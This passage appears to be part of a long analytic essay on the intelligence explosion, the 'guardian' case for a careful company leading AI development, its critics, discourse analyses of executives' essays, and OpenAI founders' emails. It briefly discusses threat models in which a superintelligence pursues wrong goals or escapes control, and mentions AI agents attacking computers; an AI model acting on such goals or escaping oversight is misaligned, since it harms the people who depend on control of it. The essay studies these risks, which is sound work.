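In the invented example, the winner decided the whole outcome. That is realistic only if takeoff is fast enough to make a small lead permanent, so the faster the takeoff, the more important it is that the leader is careful.

Speed also makes care less effective. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that using weaker models to supervise stronger ones, or having AI do safety research, becomes less workable if an explosion begins suddenly and unpredictably. The Council on Foreign Relations article predicts that the time needed for an innovation will shrink from months to seconds. At that speed, nobody could inspect one generation of machines before the next arrived, so a careful company would be in the same position as a careless one.

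The next table keeps the entrant's one-in-four chance of winning and the cost of two points a year, and changes the other two numbers.

| Takeoff | Share of the outcome that the leader decides | Difference the leader's care makes | Entry stops paying at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 20% | 20 points | 6 months |
| Fast | 80% | 15 points | 18 months |
| Almost instant | 100% | 2 points | 3 months |

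On these figures, the guardian claim is strongest in the middle, where a lead matters and the leader still has time to use it. Ord's argument that training runs set a minimum length for each generation makes the last row unlikely, which helps Anthropic's case. But if a company argues that it must lead because an explosion would be extremely fast, that speed is also a reason to doubt that its lead would help.

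A careful developer that kept control of the machines would still pose the challenge of concentrated power. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) lists this challenge separately from a takeover by AI.

### Opponents who expect an explosion

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, believe in the intelligence explosion and conclude that no company should pursue it. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast et al., 2025), which they wrote with colleagues, argues that AI will not stop at the human level. It gives the example of Go, where programs went within a year from never beating the weakest human professionals to never losing to the best. It also argues that a superintelligence would very probably pursue goals of its own, and that these would very probably be the wrong ones because nobody knows how to give it the right ones. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore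 expect human extinction if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like present methods.

If this is right, the third premise is true but does little to support the argument. Suppose a careless developer's system carries a 95% risk and a careful one's carries 94%. A careful developer that enters with a one-in-four chance of winning then reduces the risk by a quarter of a percentage point. It would cancel that reduction if it brought the date forward by six or seven weeks. MIRI instead wants governments to stop all developers.

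Amodei replies that the risk of disaster depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can look inside it, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong, so building AI is unlike rolling dice with fixed odds. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei asserts, without argument, that AI will go well if everyone does their job. A better reply is that MIRI might be wrong. If there is even a one-in-four chance that care makes a 20-point difference, it makes a five-point difference on average, and entry is worthwhile if it loses less than about seven months.

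That reply works only if nobody can stop the race. It also makes the dispute easier to settle, because the answer depends on how much present safety methods would achieve with a system smarter than its makers. Both sides agree that the danger is large. The Future of Life Institute quotes Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, as putting the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10%.

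In November 2026 Soares signed *The MisAnthropic Statement*, a much broader protest that CAIS organised on the eve of Anthropic's stock-market debut. The statement accuses the company of warning that self-improving AI could escape control while racing "to build it first". It also accuses Anthropic of using its safety image to win over investors, staff and the public while weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for rules that suit it. About 430 people had signed by the next evening, according to *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart* (Frank, 2026). They included Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute.

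The first accusation does not refute the guardian claim, because if the five premises are true, a company can warn of a danger and build the dangerous thing without contradicting itself. The charge about weakened pledges is more damaging because it is evidence against the fourth premise.

The signatories disagree about the explosion. Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible, signed alongside Émile Torres, who regards the pursuit of AGI as ideology. Their agreement is evidence of little beyond how widely people distrust Anthropic. Dan Hendrycks, who runs CAIS, gave the best reason for that distrust. Constantin quotes his warning about a company that persuades itself that "its own dominance is the greater good". Anthropic judged all five premises itself, and it had a great deal to gain from believing them.

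Aguirre wants Anthropic to stop work on self-improvement immediately and press for a law that makes its competitors stop too. Anthropic's defenders can reply that if the law never passed, the company would have given up the lead to competitors, and that legislators listen to companies at the frontier. But Anthropic would be an unusually convincing witness if it had given up billions of dollars to make its case.

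### Opponents who think the idea serves power

In *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (2025), James O'Sullivan, who teaches digital humanities at University College Cork, objects that executives who warn of extinction cast themselves as "humanity's reluctant guardians". He thinks this role suits them because it calls for enormous investment, little regulation and decisions by very few people. Each company justifies its haste by pointing to a less careful competitor, so none has a reason to pause.

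He also explains how the first premise could start out false and become true. Investors fund AGI because it seems near, researchers go where the money and prestige are, and governments put off regulation to avoid holding back their own companies. AGI then arrives on schedule because people who believed the forecast supplied the resources to build it. He writes that technology leaders who call progress unstoppable mean that nobody can stop them.

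His account of OpenAI's crisis in November 2023 bears on the fourth premise. The board tried to dismiss Altman because it doubted his candour. Staff threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and Altman came back while board members resigned. OpenAI had given control to a non-profit board so that the board could overrule commercial pressure, but the arrangement failed when the board used its power against the chief executive. This is only indirect evidence about safety, because the dispute was not about whether to release a dangerous model, but a dispute about that would involve even more money.

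Meanwhile, O'Sullivan argues that people suffer from the AI that already exists. Warehouse workers carry devices that plan their routes and time their breaks. Badly paid moderators watch violence and child abuse so that software can learn to filter it. Ordinary politics could deal with these harms, and voters do not need to understand neural networks to decide whether the police should use software that predicts crime. He points to unions that have negotiated terms for how algorithms are used to manage workers, and to indigenous organisations in Canada and New Zealand that treat data as a shared resource whose use needs collective consent.

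The main reply is that an idea can be useful to powerful people and still be true. O'Sullivan calls superintelligence theoretical and notes that since the mid-twentieth century researchers have promised human-level AI within a couple of decades. That record was a fair reason for doubt in 2025, but it is a weaker one now that, within a year, AI has solved a Millennium Prize problem and come to lead a quarter of Anthropic's research.

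His claim that talk of extinction crowds out present harms is also hard to establish from laws and speeches. He objects that a US executive order on AI put its strictest duties on the makers of very large models, but he says the order also dealt with civil rights, labour and discrimination. Experiments on whether people who read about extinction care less about present harms are a better test.

The idea also does not always favour the companies, since MIRI uses it to demand that governments shut down the companies' most important projects. O'Sullivan himself suggests that developers should have to prove a system safe before they deploy it, and that treaties could limit the most dangerous research. MIRI would welcome both. But he is right that the guardian claim leaves out the public. Even if all five premises are true, they give a company a reason to build AI without giving anyone else a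 reason to leave the decision to that company.

### Opponents who think an explosion is the wrong frame

Smith says that almost every discussion of AI safety he hears in San Francisco centres on one event, in which AI passes a threshold and becomes godlike almost at once. He has come to doubt that this is the right discussion to have. A good case for his doubt starts with the dangers that don't depend on an intelligence explosion. The same model is equally dangerous whether people built it in five years or machines built it in five weeks. Whether a criminal can use it to attack computers or design a biological weapon depends largely on its safeguards, as Amodei also says.

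Debating the explosion can also make good news seem more reassuring than it is. Smith reports that Naam has followed up his September essay by arguing that swarms of AI agents are less effective than many people believe. If Naam is right, an explosion is further away, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face's computers are no less dangerous.

Without an intelligence explosion, the claim that the world's safety depends on a careful AI company staying ahead loses most of its urgency. A small lead would seldom become permanent, and regulators would have time to raise everyone's standards. A careful AI company would be valuable in the same way as a careful aircraft manufacturer, whether or not it was ahead of its competitors.

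The reply is that regulators have that time only if progress is slow enough. Suppose a law takes three years to pass. At the ordinary pace, it will apply to systems three years more advanced than the ones legislators had in mind. If AI has made research three times faster, the systems will have advanced by what would ordinarily take nine years. The speed of progress therefore matters for safety even if there is never an intelligence explosion. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told Fortune that companies have for years used each generation of models to help build the next, with minor improvements and no big creative leaps. Aguirre answered in the same article that they are now much closer to the big leaps.

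Much of what Amodei now proposes would be useful with or without an intelligence explosion. Mowshowitz lists Amodei's five principles for new laws. The first three are risk assessments, testing with audits, and outside evaluators with the same access as employees, and none of these depends on an explosion. The fourth, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, makes little sense unless an explosion is possible. The fifth is a slower pace at the frontier generally. All five would apply to careless developers as well as careful ones, so which developer leads would matter less as more of the principles became law.

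## Discourse analyses of company texts

Readers can test a company's reasons for building AI one by one, as with the five premises of the guardian claim. Discourse analysts instead study how the wording of the same documents can make one future look natural and one group of people look like the right ones to bring it about. O'Sullivan did this when he wrote that executives cast themselves as reluctant guardians. Since 2025 several researchers have done it more systematically, in one case with more than 400 articles. Most of them write about AGI or AI risk in general, and few discuss the intelligence explosion.

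### How the method works

Most of these researchers use critical discourse analysis, which treats language as a way of exercising power as well as of describing the world. A study usually has four steps:

1. The analyst chooses texts by a stated rule, such as essays by chief executives from a certain period.
2. The analyst marks, or codes, features of the wording: who is the subject of each verb, how certain the writer sounds, which metaphors recur, and what the writer leaves out.
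3. The analyst relates these choices to the writer's position, for example by asking what a company with investors gains from them.
4. The analyst compares texts, to separate one author's habits from features that many authors share.

*Catastrophic Yet Beneficial* (Molina Avila, 2025), a master's dissertation at the London School of Economics, uses the linguist Ruth Wodak's version of discourse analysis. Wodak's five questions are what names a writer gives to people and things, what qualities the writer attributes to them, what arguments the writer uses, whose point of view the writer takes, and whether the writer strengthens claims or tones them down.

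The fifth question is useful for analysing a passage that Molina Avila quotes from OpenAI's website. OpenAI wrote that superintelligence "will be the most impactful technology humanity has ever invented", "could help us" with the world's problems, and "could also be very dangerous". It used "will" for the technology's importance and "could" for its benefits and dangers. This wording treats the existence of superintelligence as certain, though it may leave a reader unsure whether superintelligence will be good or bad.

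Linguists have criticised critical discourse analysis for decades. Pérez-Urbina (2025), in *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, sums up their complaints that the analyst's politics can bias the reading, that the procedure is often loose, and that analysts seldom check their claims against other evidence. Molina Avila acknowledges the first problem, writing that the method openly sides with dominated groups and that analysts can reach different conclusions from the same texts.

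### Shared visions and self-fulfilling promises

Several of the studies use the concept of a sociotechnical imaginary, which Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim introduced in 2009. It is a widely shared vision of a desirable future reached through science and technology. Institutions support the vision, and leaders perform it in public. Jasanoff and Kim's examples were national, such as South Korea's hope of using nuclear power to develop the country.

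Barkett (2026), in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, stresses three features of an imaginary. It is more than a forecast because it includes a view of how people ought to live. It also depends on who performs it. A prediction from the head of OpenAI can become part of a public vision, while the same words from an anonymous blogger would carry little weight. And once enough people accept an imaginary, they stop noticing its assumptions. Barkett applies the concept to companies because they now define a technology's future, as governments used to. Voters cannot remove a chief executive as they can a government.

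The sociology of expectations studies how promises affect the present. A promise can attract money, staff and official support that make the promised thing more likely, as O'Sullivan argued about AGI. Discourse analysts therefore have a reason to study forecasts whether or not they are accurate. But investors have also funded many technologies that never worked.

### Barkett's four moves

Barkett compared two essays from autumn 2024, Altman's "The Intelligence Age" and Amodei's "Machines of Loving Grace". By Barkett's count, Altman's has about 1,000 words and Amodei's about 10,000. Altman writes with great confidence, while Amodei hedges and calculates. Although the two men run competing companies and have reason to sound different, Barkett found the same four moves in both essays.

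In the first move, the author rejects the role of prophet and then takes it on. Amodei begins by explaining that he had seldom written about AI's benefits because he wanted to concentrate on risks and to avoid sounding like a propagandist, a grandiose visionary or a science-fiction fan. He says he is put off by leaders who talk as if they were "a prophet leading their people to salvation". He then predicts cures for most diseases, a doubled human lifespan and the lasting triumph of liberal democracy. Barkett thinks this kind of essay pushes any author towards prophecy, and does not accuse Amodei of bad faith.

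The evidence that Altman does the same is much weaker. Barkett cites his remark that the new age "will not be an entirely positive story", which Altman follows by calling the benefits tremendous. Altman concedes a risk but doesn't mention prophets or propaganda, so Barkett has shown the first move only in Amodei's essay.

The second move presents AGI as the next step in history. Altman goes from the Stone Age through the Agricultural and Industrial Ages, then describes a "path to the Intelligence Age". Barkett points out that a path exists before anyone chooses to walk along it. Altman also reduces decades of research to three words, "deep learning worked". Barkett calls this a passive construction. It is grammatically active, but Altman does leave out the researchers who made deep learning work and the investors who paid for it.

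Amodei writes that humanity "was already headed" towards democracy and the rule of law, and that AI could get it there faster. Barkett concludes that this makes opponents of AGI seem to oppose moral progress. But in this passage Amodei treats democracy, not AGI, as nearly destined, and he qualifies even that with "if not inevitably, then at least as a statistical tendency". He calls AI an opportunity, which people can turn down.

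In the third move, the author concedes a risk without changing the conclusion. Altman admits that AI will change people's jobs, but adds that nobody today wishes to be a lamplighter. Amodei lists five limits on what intelligence can achieve, such as the speed of experiments, but is still very hopeful in his forecast for biology.

The fourth move implies that the company is indispensable. Barkett found that neither author discusses competitors, revenue or investors, and that Amodei names Anthropic only twice. Both use "we" sometimes for humanity and sometimes for the people building AI, and neither suggests another institution that might lead. The future they describe therefore seems to need their companies, though they never say so. The shifting "we" is good evidence for this claim, because a reader can point to the sentence where its meaning changes. Their silence about the companies is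 poor evidence, since if Amodei had mentioned Anthropic on every page, a critic could have called that self-promotion and used it to support the same claim.

### One passage, two analysts

Barkett and Pérez-Urbina both analysed a sentence in which Altman writes that after "thousands of years of compounding scientific discovery and technological progress", "we have figured ...", make it into chips and supply them with power, resulting in "systems capable of creating increasingly capable artificial intelligence". Altman adds that this may be the most consequential fact in history so far.

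Barkett first reads Altman's "we" as all of humanity, and "have figured out" as placing the discovery at the end of a very long accumulation. In this reading, beginning with sand makes the computer chip look like something that grew out of the earth. Altman also calls the result a fact rather than a decision or an investment.

No company, investor or government appears in the sentence, and nobody in it chooses between possible kinds of AI. These omissions are useful to Altman, who argues in the same essay for many more chips and much more energy. If all of history has been leading to chips, a company that asks for more of them seems to be acting for humanity.

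Pérez-Urbina also thinks the sentence makes AI look inevitable and helps to justify enormous spending. But he notes that Altman introduces it as "one narrow way to look at human history", which Barkett's quotation leaves out, and softens the claim that follows with "may", which Barkett doesn't mention. Pérez-Urbina also observes that Altman gives people the active role. Figuring something out means solving a problem on purpose, so Barkett's comparison with water running down to the sea goes too far.

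Only Barkett contrasts Altman's wording with the decisions of investors and institutions. This contrast is the most reliable part of either reading, because any reader can check that Altman's sentence names no company or investor. Neither analyst discusses the end of the sentence, about systems that create more capable AI, although that part is closest to the idea of an intelligence explosion.

### Telling the moves from careful writing

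Good writers admit what they do not know, give some history and deal with objections. Barkett expected the complaint that admitting uncertainty is just ordinary hedging, and proposed a test for whether a concession is honest. To pass, it must narrow the claims that follow it, introduce real alternatives, or still matter by the end of the essay. Barkett thinks Amodei's opening remarks about prophets and propaganda do none of these things.

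That verdict on the opening is reasonable, but the same test supports a different verdict on Amodei's five limits. He uses them to reject an almost instant singularity, and settles on a roughly tenfold speed-up in biology. His concession therefore removed the most extreme form of the intelligence explosion from his forecast. He remained optimistic, but it is not necessarily wrong for an author to keep the main conclusion after considering an objection.

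Suppose a doctor writes: "I distrust miracle cures. Medicine has been defeating infections for a century, and this vaccine is the next step. It gives some children a fever, but it prevents far more deaths. We need trained nurses to deliver it." This passage contains all four moves, and every sentence could be true. A reader would have to look up the figures on fevers and deaths to find out whether the doctor is misleading anyone.

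It is more useful to ask what would change the author's conclusion. In 2023 Anthropic promised to warn others if safety proved unsolvable. It thereby specified a finding that would change its course, and outsiders can later check whether it kept the promise. Altman's remark about an "entirely positive story" contains no commitment.

Barkett's explanation for the likeness is also hard to test with only two texts. Barkett argues that the companies' shared position pulls their leaders towards the same vision, though imitation and market pressure may play a part. But both texts are essays by chief executives about the benefits of AI, published within weeks of each other, and such essays would probably resemble each other anyway. Amodei's position also does not determine his subject, since he later wrote about 19,000 words on the dangers of AI from the same position.

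It would help to compare OpenAI and Anthropic with companies in other positions. Barkett says that none of these has exactly the same combination of technical lead and public concern for safety, and suggests studying Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Mark Zuckerberg's letter on personal superintelligence would be a good third case, because he discusses his rivals' plans in it.

### Fourteen texts by executives and investors

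Pérez-Urbina tried to make discourse analysis less dependent on the analyst's impressions by scoring texts. He listed 19 people with power over how AI is funded and built, including the heads of the largest AI companies and partners at venture capital firms. An initial search found 32 essays, articles and book chapters. He kept two texts by each of the seven most engaged authors: Altman, Amodei, Marc Andreessen, Vinod Khosla, Sundar Pichai, Mustafa Suleyman and Hemant Taneja. The 14 texts date from 2017 to 2025.

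He looked for what he calls the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine, an excessive trust in technology as the best answer to complex social problems. He coded each sentence for signs of this trust, for direct contradictions of it, and for how its author responds to worries about AI. Stronger signs count double. In his example, a 2,000-word text has six sentences that present technology as the engine of progress and four that overvalue efficiency, which is three and two per 1,000 words. The first kind counts double, so the score is 3 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 8.

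If the author's responses to worries add another 2 points, the text has 10 points for the doctrine and 5 against, and its final score is the difference, 5. A second measure divides the smaller total by the sum of both, which here gives 5/15, or 0.33. This measure ranges from 0 for a completely one-sided text to 0.5 for an evenly balanced one.

In ten of the 14 texts, the author describes a nearly utopian future and claims that technology is the main driver of progress. In 13, the author concedes some risk and then manages or justifies it in a way that favours technology. The exception is Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist Manifesto", in which Pérez-Urbina found no concessions. The pattern in the other 13 matches Barkett's third move, here in a larger and more varied set of texts.

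The scoring rules make that result less striking, however. Admitting a risk counts as one point against the doctrine, and proposing a technical remedy counts as two points for it. An engineer who wrote that brakes can lock on ice and that sensors can prevent this would score a net point for techno-supremacy. Refuting a worry also counts as a point for the doctrine, even if the refutation is correct. Pérez-Urbina says that the scores are rough guides to which texts deserve a closer reading and do not measure anyone's beliefs.

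He also reports that five of the seven authors became more favourable to the doctrine over time. With two texts per author, this means only that the later one scored higher. If each author's score were equally likely to rise or fall, five or more of the seven would rise about 23% of the time. Altman's score rose sharply between a newspaper article in July 2024 and "The Intelligence Age" that September. He may have changed his mind in two months, but a newspaper article about rivalry with authoritarian states also calls for a different tone from a personal essay about the future.

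Pérez-Urbina and Barkett disagree about "Machines of Loving Grace". Pérez-Urbina puts it in a milder category, benign techno-optimism, because Amodei balances his hopes with non-technical remedies and denies that technology brings progress by itself. Barkett thinks that such qualifications make the prophecy more persuasive. Pérez-Urbina allows for this too, and warns that benign techno-optimism could serve as a shield against stronger criticism. Both see the same qualifications in the essay but differ over their effect on readers, which neither studied.

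### OpenAI's vocabulary

Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026) assembled the largest collection of company texts for *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*. They gathered 424 articles from OpenAI's website, dated December 2015 to July 2025, and 30 research publications. They counted words by computer, grouped related phrases, and read the passages about ethics.

Only 16 of the 424 web articles, or 3.8%, contain the word "ethics" or a variant of it. The words "safe" and "safety" appear 687 times in 2024 alone, and "risk" 386 times. Even among the 52 research articles that OpenAI labels "Ethics & Safety", only seven use the word "ethics" in the main text. The word is more common in research publications, appearing in 31 of the 180 that the team checked. Two of the three publications that use it most had authors from outside OpenAI.

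The yearly counts for "ethics" seem to be numbers of articles, while those for "safety" are numbers of mentions. The "ethics" counts add up to 16, exactly the number of articles that use the word, although five of those articles use it more than once. From what the team reports, even counted by mentions, "ethics" appears at most 26 times in the web articles over the whole period, against almost 1,700 times for "safe" and "safety".

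Word counts can mislead, as "policy" shows. The word reached 143 mentions in 2017, long before OpenAI wrote much about regulation. Most of these mentions used the word in its reinforcement learning sense. Reinforcement learning is a method of training by trial and error, and a policy is the program's rule for choosing actions. Wilfley and colleagues noticed this because they looked at the neighbouring words.

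They conclude that OpenAI absorbed ethics into safety, which favours technical staff and compliance over questions of justice. The numbers fit this conclusion, but an article on child safety or biased answers deals with an ethical question whatever its author calls it. They also describe ethics-washing, the use of ethics to improve a company's reputation. OpenAI hardly ever uses the word "ethics", so it is an unusual example of this unless it now uses "safety" for the same purpose. Showing this would require comparing what OpenAI wrote about safety with what it did.

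Molina Avila studied what OpenAI said about risk in Altman's testimony to the US Senate in May 2023, two interviews from the same year, and the safety pages of its website in June 2024. She argues that OpenAI draws attention to future catastrophe and away from present harms such as bias, disinformation and lost jobs. She also argues that it spreads responsibility by saying users and society must help decide how AI behaves.

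Altman's words support the second argument well. He told the senators that companies like his "bear a lot of responsibility" but that "tool users do as well". The first argument has less support. She found the interviews by searching YouTube for "OpenAI on risks", so they were likely to contain a lot about risk. The table of codes in her appendix counts 54 references to future scenarios but has no code for present harms, so it can't be used to compare the two. Altman also told the senators that GPT-4, a product already on sale, would "entirely automate away some jobs".

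### How writers argue that AI is inevitable

*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) traces the belief in inevitable progress through a century of books and essays. In 1904 the historian Henry Adams proposed a "Law of Acceleration" based on the growth of coal production. He later predicted that progress would resemble a straight line to infinity by 2025 at the latest. Vinge wrote in 1983 that the singularity was more certain than the technical means of reaching it. Kurzweil eventually extended his curves back to the beginning of the universe and called the singularity humanity's destiny.

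Fisher and Severini call people who expect AI to change society profoundly "transformationalists". Strong transformationalists think this is certain, and weak ones think it is only likely. They suspect that the old certainty still shapes the more modest forecasts. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom rejected Kurzweil's arguments and relied on surveys of experts. But the more recent survey had a response rate of 31%, and about 68% of the respondents came from conferences that the survey's creators had run. If those respondents had absorbed Kurzweil's ideas, their answers would be an old belief expressed as a respectable-looking statistic. Fisher and Severini show that this could have happened, but they don't show that it did.

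They are more convincing about Mustafa Suleyman's book *The Coming Wave* (2023). Suleyman sometimes attributes progress to demand, falling costs and executives' incentives, which people can change, but elsewhere he writes as if technology grew exponentially by its own nature and nobody could change that. An analyst can find this switch by checking who or what acts in each sentence.

Fisher and Severini's main conclusion is that experts disagree about AI's future mostly for philosophical reasons. They reduce the dispute to three questions that they think science cannot settle: whether a machine can be intelligent, how far ahead anyone can predict, and whether innovations will outpace the obstacles to further innovation. But the third question is closely related to returns to research, which economists are trying to measure. The argument for an intelligence explosion also does not need a law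 of history. Chan and colleagues rely mainly on the number of AI researchers that companies could run, and someone who finds Kurzweil's idea of destiny absurd could still accept that argument.

### Research papers about catastrophe

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) studied academic authors who warn about AI. They searched two scholarly databases in September 2024 and found 233 records. After removing duplicates and papers that did not fit their criteria, they had 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI as a threat to human existence. At least two of the three researchers read each paper.

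Bareis and colleagues report that many of the papers treat AI as a rival to humans and attach precise probabilities to very uncertain events. One author, for example, gives AGI a 5% chance of arriving within a few years. Hardly any of the papers discuss the chips, money, infrastructure or politics that such an AI would depend on. Bareis and colleagues treat the sudden intelligence explosion as partly a rhetorical device for suggesting that people have only a short time to act. They recommend that readers ask who owns the technology, what it needs to run, and what the author gains from the warning.

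Leaving out chips is a serious fault in arguments about an intelligence explosion, because a shortage of computing power could slow or stop one. Bareis and colleagues praise Thorstad as one of the few authors who address this. But they note that blogs, books and commentaries dominate the debate about AI risk, and their method excluded all of these. METR, for example, has since reviewed chips and experiments as possible bottlenecks in a note published outside the journals.

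Bareis and colleagues conclude that these catastrophes are "wishful worries" rather than plausible futures that policymakers should prioritize. This conclusion goes further than their evidence supports. A paper that ignores the supply of chips has a gap in its argument, but its conclusion may still be right. A warning that creates urgency can also be accurate.

### What the studies cover of the intelligence explosion

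| Study | Texts | Subject | Intelligence explosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barkett | Two essays by chief executives | AGI and corporate authority | Not examined |
| Pérez-Urbina | 14 texts by executives and investors | Trust in technology | Not examined |
| Wilfley and colleagues | 424 web articles and 30 publications by OpenAI | Ethics and safety vocabulary | Not examined |
| Molina Avila | OpenAI testimony, interviews and web pages | Future risks and present harms | Superintelligence only |
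| Fisher and Severini | Books and essays since 1904 | Belief in inevitable change | Examined directly |
| Bareis and colleagues | 81 research papers | AI as a threat to existence | Examined as a sudden loss of control |

The four studies that concentrate on companies therefore contain little about how companies use the idea of an intelligence explosion. They also cover no texts later than July 2025, so they miss Anthropic's "When AI builds itself" and Pachocki's "An Alien Mind".

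The method would suit these documents. In Anthropic's title, AI is both the builder and the thing being built, although the document describes people choosing research directions and reviewing code. Altman's "the takeoff has started" also mentions no people. An analyst could check whether companies name themselves when they describe safety work but present AI as the only actor when they describe self-improvement. If they do, the texts would credit the companies with the precautions but make it seem that nobody decided to create the danger.

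### Truth, sincerity and effect

How fairly a forecast is worded is little help in judging whether it is true. Altman didn't mention the investors when he wrote "deep learning worked", but deep learning did work.

Sincerity is just as hard to judge from a published text, because a believer and a cynic could write the same essay. Barkett avoids the question by attributing the four moves to the companies' position. Molina Avila is less cautious and describes OpenAI's statements as strategic constructions meant to keep its lead. She may be right, but the statements alone cannot show what the company intended.

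The studies also contain no evidence about readers. Barkett and Pérez-Urbina both say so and call for research on it. An experiment could show one group the clause "if powerful AI is coming regardless" and another group "if companies will build powerful AI regardless", then ask both whether governments could stop powerful AI from being built. A difference in their answers would show that leaving out the companies affects what readers think governments can do.

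Without such tests, claims about political effects are easy to get wrong. Molina Avila feared that talk of extinction would lead to rules aimed mainly at distant risks. Bareis and colleagues write that ties between Peter Thiel, Andreessen and Vice President JD Vance helped put existential risk at the centre of US policy. The history in Pérez-Urbina's study suggests the opposite. In early 2025 the Trump administration replaced an executive order focused on safety with one that removed barriers to AI, and Vance told a summit in Paris that he had come to discuss opportunity, not safety. Andreessen's manifesto is the only text in which Pérez-Urbina found no concession to risk.

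### The critics' own texts

Barkett, Pérez-Urbina, Wilfley and colleagues, and Molina Avila coded only texts by companies, executives or investors, so their studies cannot show whether critics write the same way. Fisher and Severini also examine sceptics. The forecaster Theodore Modis accused Kurzweil of mistaking the steep middle of an S-shaped curve for endless growth. But in 2005 Modis had fitted an S-shaped curve to internet use and predicted that it would level off at around 72%. In the United States it has since passed 90%. Fisher and Severini conclude that both men trusted a favourite curve too much.

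Suzanne van Geuns, a scholar of religion, discusses both technology leaders and their critics in an essay for The Immanent Frame, an online forum on religion and public life. She finds that Altman, Amodei and Andreessen all announce a new age and treat the past as preparation for it. Altman, for instance, thanks earlier generations for building the "scaffolding" of progress. Torres calls this kind of belief a secular religion and means it as an accusation. Van Geuns replies that eugenicists such as Francis Galton also wanted science to take over the work of religion, and that eugenics was ordinary science in the early twentieth century. She therefore thinks ties to eugenics are too widespread for the link Gebru and Torres draw between AI and eugenics to discredit one movement.

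She also connects Torres's criticism to Torres's own life, which began with an evangelical childhood and led to militant atheism, then into the AI movement and out again. This history may explain why Torres notices religious patterns, but it doesn't affect whether Torres is right. Likewise, AI founders' biographies may explain their views but don't affect whether those views are right.

The analysts' own papers contain some of the rhetorical moves they describe. Barkett concedes that there is no comparable company to test the theory on, then says that this makes the claim "more defensible rather than less". Pérez-Urbina ends a critique of technological fixes by proposing an AI tool to detect faith in them, though he says he does not mean the tool as a fix. Fisher and Severini, who both work in a university's government department, want more political theorists in debates about AI. Most authors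 concede limits and think their own field is useful, so these moves are no reason to suspect the analysts' motives.

Companies still deserve closer scrutiny than professors, because they control the technology and have far more money at stake. But to show that certain moves are typical of companies, analysts would need to compare them with other writers. They could remove the names from essays by executives, critics and scientists in other fields, and ask coders to look for the four moves in each. If the moves turned up equally often, they would be habits of persuasive writing in general.

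## Emails, court exhibits and investor documents

Private messages are better evidence than published essays of what executives think about self-improving AI. So are documents that can get a company sued if they are false. Both can be used to test whether company leaders sincerely expect AI to improve itself and want it in careful hands, or whether they use the idea to raise money and shape the rules.

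### The private case for OpenAI

On 25 May 2015 Altman emailed Elon Musk, who was already warning the public about AI. Altman had been wondering whether humanity could be stopped from developing it, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a Manhattan Project for AI, with a non-profit structure so that the technology would belong to the world. The email is the first in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation of emails made public through Musk's later lawsuit and OpenAI's replies to it.

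This contains most of the guardian claim, though Altman didn't explain why another developer would be more careful than Google. He was less blunt in public. In his blog posts that year he asked governments to regulate the technology, and in December OpenAI's founders wrote only that they wanted a leading institution that prioritized a good outcome for everyone.

The email was private, but Altman was asking a billionaire who feared AI for help and may have picked the argument most likely to work. Musk's messages are better evidence of belief because the money at stake was his. In February 2016 he urged his co-founders to pay whatever it took to hire the best people. He wrote that DeepMind, which Google owned, was causing him "extreme mental stress", and that it would be very bad news if DeepMind won, because of its "one mind to rule the world" philosophy.

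The founders' remedy also concentrated power. In a June 2015 email, which The Verge (2026) lists among the trial exhibits, Altman set out a five-part plan for the laboratory. He wanted to create the first general AI and use it to empower individuals. Where it was unclear how to use the technology for the good of the world, a five-person board including Altman and Musk would decide.

Musk also told Altman and Brockman that less than $100 million would seem paltry beside what Google and Facebook could spend, according to The Verge (2024). He wanted them to announce a $1 billion commitment and promised to cover whatever others did not. Fortune (2024) reports that, according to OpenAI, Musk gave the non-profit less than $45 million and other donors gave more than $90 million. The announced sum was about seven times their combined total.

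### Takeoff as a reason for secrecy

Scott Alexander's story about sending bomb instructions to every household reached OpenAI's founders within weeks. On 2 January 2016 Ilya Sutskever, the head of research, wrote to the others that if takeoff is fast and a safe AI is harder to build than an unsafe one, publishing everything helps any unscrupulous person with enough hardware. He concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. His email, to which Musk replied "Yup", said that the "Open" in OpenAI meant that everyone should benefit and that it was "totally OK to not share the science", although sharing was a good way to recruit people for the time being.

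Of all the emails, this one is the most relevant to an intelligence explosion. It is fairly strong evidence that the founders took a fast takeoff seriously, because OpenAI published it in 2024 for a different purpose, to show that Musk had agreed to secrecy. Secrecy is also good for business, but OpenAI had no product to protect in January 2016. The email reflects less well on the founders' candour, because they privately agreed that openness was temporary only weeks after presenting it to the public as a principle.

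In an email of 19 February 2016, which OpenAI later released, Sutskever also admitted to Musk that nobody could build human-level AI yet because "we lack key ideas". He listed several unsolved problems and said the field was doing "pretty badly with language". Someone who talked about AGI mainly to get money from Musk would have had a reason to make it sound closer.

### Who would control AGI

By the summer of 2017 the founders were negotiating over a for-profit company, because they had come to think they needed far more computing power than donations could buy. Shivon Zilis, acting as a go-between, gave Musk a summary of a meeting with Brockman and Sutskever. Their main objection, according to the summary quoted by PC Gamer, was that Musk might end up in "absolute control".

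On 20 September Sutskever wrote to Musk and Altman on behalf of himself and Brockman. The email, reproduced in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, begins by calling the talks the "highest stakes conversation" Sutskever and Brockman had ever had. They agreed with Musk that Hassabis might create an "AGI dictatorship", so they wrote that it was a bad idea to set up a company in which Musk could become the dictator.

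They had doubts about Altman too. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* quotes them complaining that they had not been able to fully trust his judgements and asking him, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" Musk replied that he had had enough and would stop funding OpenAI until they committed to staying.

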